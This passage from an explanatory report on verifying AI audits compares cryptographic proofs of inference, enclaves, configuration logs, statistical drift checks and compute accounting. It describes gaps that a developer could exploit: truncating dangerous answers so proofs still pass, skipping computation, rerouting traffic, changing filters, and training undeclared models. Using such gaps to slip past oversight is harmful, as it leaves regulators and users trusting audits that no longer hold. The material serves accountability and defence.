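The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash. It then runs the model, records the intermediate numbers and encodes them as polynomials, which are curves such as straight lines and parabolas. The checker tests the curves at random points. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the developer claims the wrong line and the checker compares it with the right one at a random point out of 2 billion, the checker has at most a 1 in 2 billion chance of missing the error. More complicated curves can cross more often, but only at a limited number of points. Random numbers mixed into the proof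 hide the weights.

Producing the proof takes far more work than running the model. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presents a system for small language models that can prove an answer from GPT-2 in about 22 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that another system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) still called such proofs infeasible for large models.

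Papers from November 2026 report much larger ones. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system for models with about 30 billion parameters and compares it with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a third system that checks only random samples of the computation.

| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion parameters, 16.15 billion of them active for each token | Qwen3-0.6B |
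| Proving speed | 388 seconds for one run | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU | About 111 tokens a second on one GPU | 450 seconds for one proof |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| What it checks | The whole computation | The whole answer, including where it stops | By default, one token per proof | Random samples |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and a 4,096-token proof costs about 6.4 cents. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an ordinary server takes to read the same text. The two ratios have different baselines, so they don't show which system is faster.

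If each of M's 10,000 exchanges filled one of FlashProve's 1,024-token windows, proving them all at 111 tokens a second would take about 26 hours on one GPU. That is practical for an important test, but the default proof would check only one token in each window. An optional setting checks every token of an answer by a looser standard. Even with this setting, according to Solberg, a truncated answer passes as a shorter answer. A developer could cut off M's four misjudged answers after the refusal, before the attack code, and still have valid proofs.

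Sable closes this gap but does not hide the weights. If a company used it with a closed model, the proofs would reveal the weights after about 20,000 uses. Solberg therefore recommends it for open models.

Another problem is that the proofs apply to a modified model. Developers normally run models with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. Sable and FlashProve need exact arithmetic, so they first convert the model's numbers to whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. On two standard tests, its versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. That gap may not matter in a test of school mathematics, but it could easily change a count of 6 in 10,000.

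FlashProve-Next checks the original arithmetic and allows for rounding. Under its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work to produce. Song, an independent researcher, argues that common ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model, affect much more than half of the computation. That may be true of a company cutting costs, but one trying to change a few dangerous answers would need to alter very little.

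*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a check that needs much less computation. The model's operator commits to its intermediate values in a Merkle tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, and then reveals the values and weights along one path through the network. The check can miss errors outside that path, and each use discloses a small part of the model.

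### Checking the model that users get

M's developer could prove everything about the March test and then serve its users something else. Song lists cost-saving changes that a customer would rarely notice: using a smaller model at busy times, compressing the weights, keeping less of the conversation in memory, changing the hidden instructions, allowing less time for reasoning, or reusing a stored answer to a similar question.

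Some of these changes do not alter the weights. When M's developer replaced filter version 4 with version 5, the hash of checkpoint 7 stayed the same. The developer should therefore also hash a configuration file that lists the filters, the hidden instructions, the settings for generating answers and the rules for choosing a model, and log every change to it.

Routing even a small share of requests to another model can change the overall compliance rate. Suppose M complies with 1 in 1,000 requests, but the developer sends 5% of all requests to a cheaper model that complies with 20 in 1,000. Without any change to either model, the overall rate would be 1.95 in 1,000, nearly twice the limit.

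An outsider can look for changes by comparing answers over time. Suppose an auditor sends M 1,000 borderline requests in March, and it refuses 50% of them. In June she sends the same requests through ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer can't single her out, and 60% are refused. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 points, so something has probably changed. If the developer had sent only a tenth of its traffic to the new model, the difference would be 1 point, and she would need about 100 times as many requests to detect it as clearly.

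This method costs little to run and works on a model of any size. She can't use it to determine whether the developer changed the weights, a filter or the hidden instructions. The service may also have become worse at refusing dangerous requests even if it handles borderline ones as before. A difference is best used as a reason to ask for the configuration log.

More precise methods compare the model's internal activations or rerun it with the same random settings. Song points out that customers of a closed model lack the weights, hidden instructions and settings needed for this. Evaluators who work inside a company may have them, so the objection applies mainly to outside customers.

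*Attestable Audits* also uses its enclave to run the model in everyday use. The enclave loads the model, checks its hash against the audited model's hash and shuts down if they differ. It then returns each answer with a signed statement that links the answer to the model and the audit result. Users would know that the answer came from the audited weights, but not whether the developer had passed it through a filter outside the enclave.

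Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its software or its users' behaviour can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They recommend automatically monitoring changes in the service's behaviour and configuration between full audits.

### Finding models that nobody declared

All these methods start with a model that somebody has identified. If M's developer secretly trained a more capable model and used it inside the company, M's records would still be in order.

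Records of computing use can reveal GPU time that a company has not accounted for. Suppose a company has 10,000 GPUs, which provide 21.6 million GPU-hours over 90 days, and can account for 19 million. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per GPU, the other 2.6 million hours would allow about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. That is too few to train a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but enough to train a smaller one or to do substantial further training on an existing model. The GPUs might also have been idle or under repair during those hours. An auditor would need the schedules and electricity bills to find out, and would miss any computers the company rented under another name.

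Researchers are also working on proofs of how a developer trained a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) needed 16 to 131 seconds to prove each 512-token sample for models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, not counting the time to commit to the weights. Such a proof could support a developer's account of how it trained a declared model, but it would not reveal a model that the developer did not declare.

### What works at frontier scale

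Developers of even the largest models can use hashes, time-stamped commitments and append-only logs today. A regulator could require M's developer to make time-stamped commitments to its test plan before the test, to all the answers on the day the test finishes, and to each change in configuration. Statistical comparison can also be used now, but only to detect large changes.

Enclaves and proofs remain experimental for frontier models. *Attestable Audits* tested an 8-billion-parameter model and reported in 2025 that enclaves could not yet combine several GPUs, which the largest models need. Song adds that GPU enclaves do not cover other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs. FlashProve has handled a large model, but only an open, heavily compressed one and only in passages of 1,024 tokens, far less text than an AI agent produces in hours of work. None of the papers reports a proof of the answers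 that a closed frontier model gives to the public.

Re-performance is simpler for most audits, because an auditor with access to checkpoint 7 and its filters needs neither a special chip nor a proof. She still has to confirm that the developer gave her the right checkpoint. She can do this by comparing its hash with the hash in the log and the hash of the weights on the servers customers use.

Enclaves and proofs would be most useful where the parties won't share that access, such as between two governments that distrust each other. Brundage and colleagues have this kind of case in mind for AAL-4.
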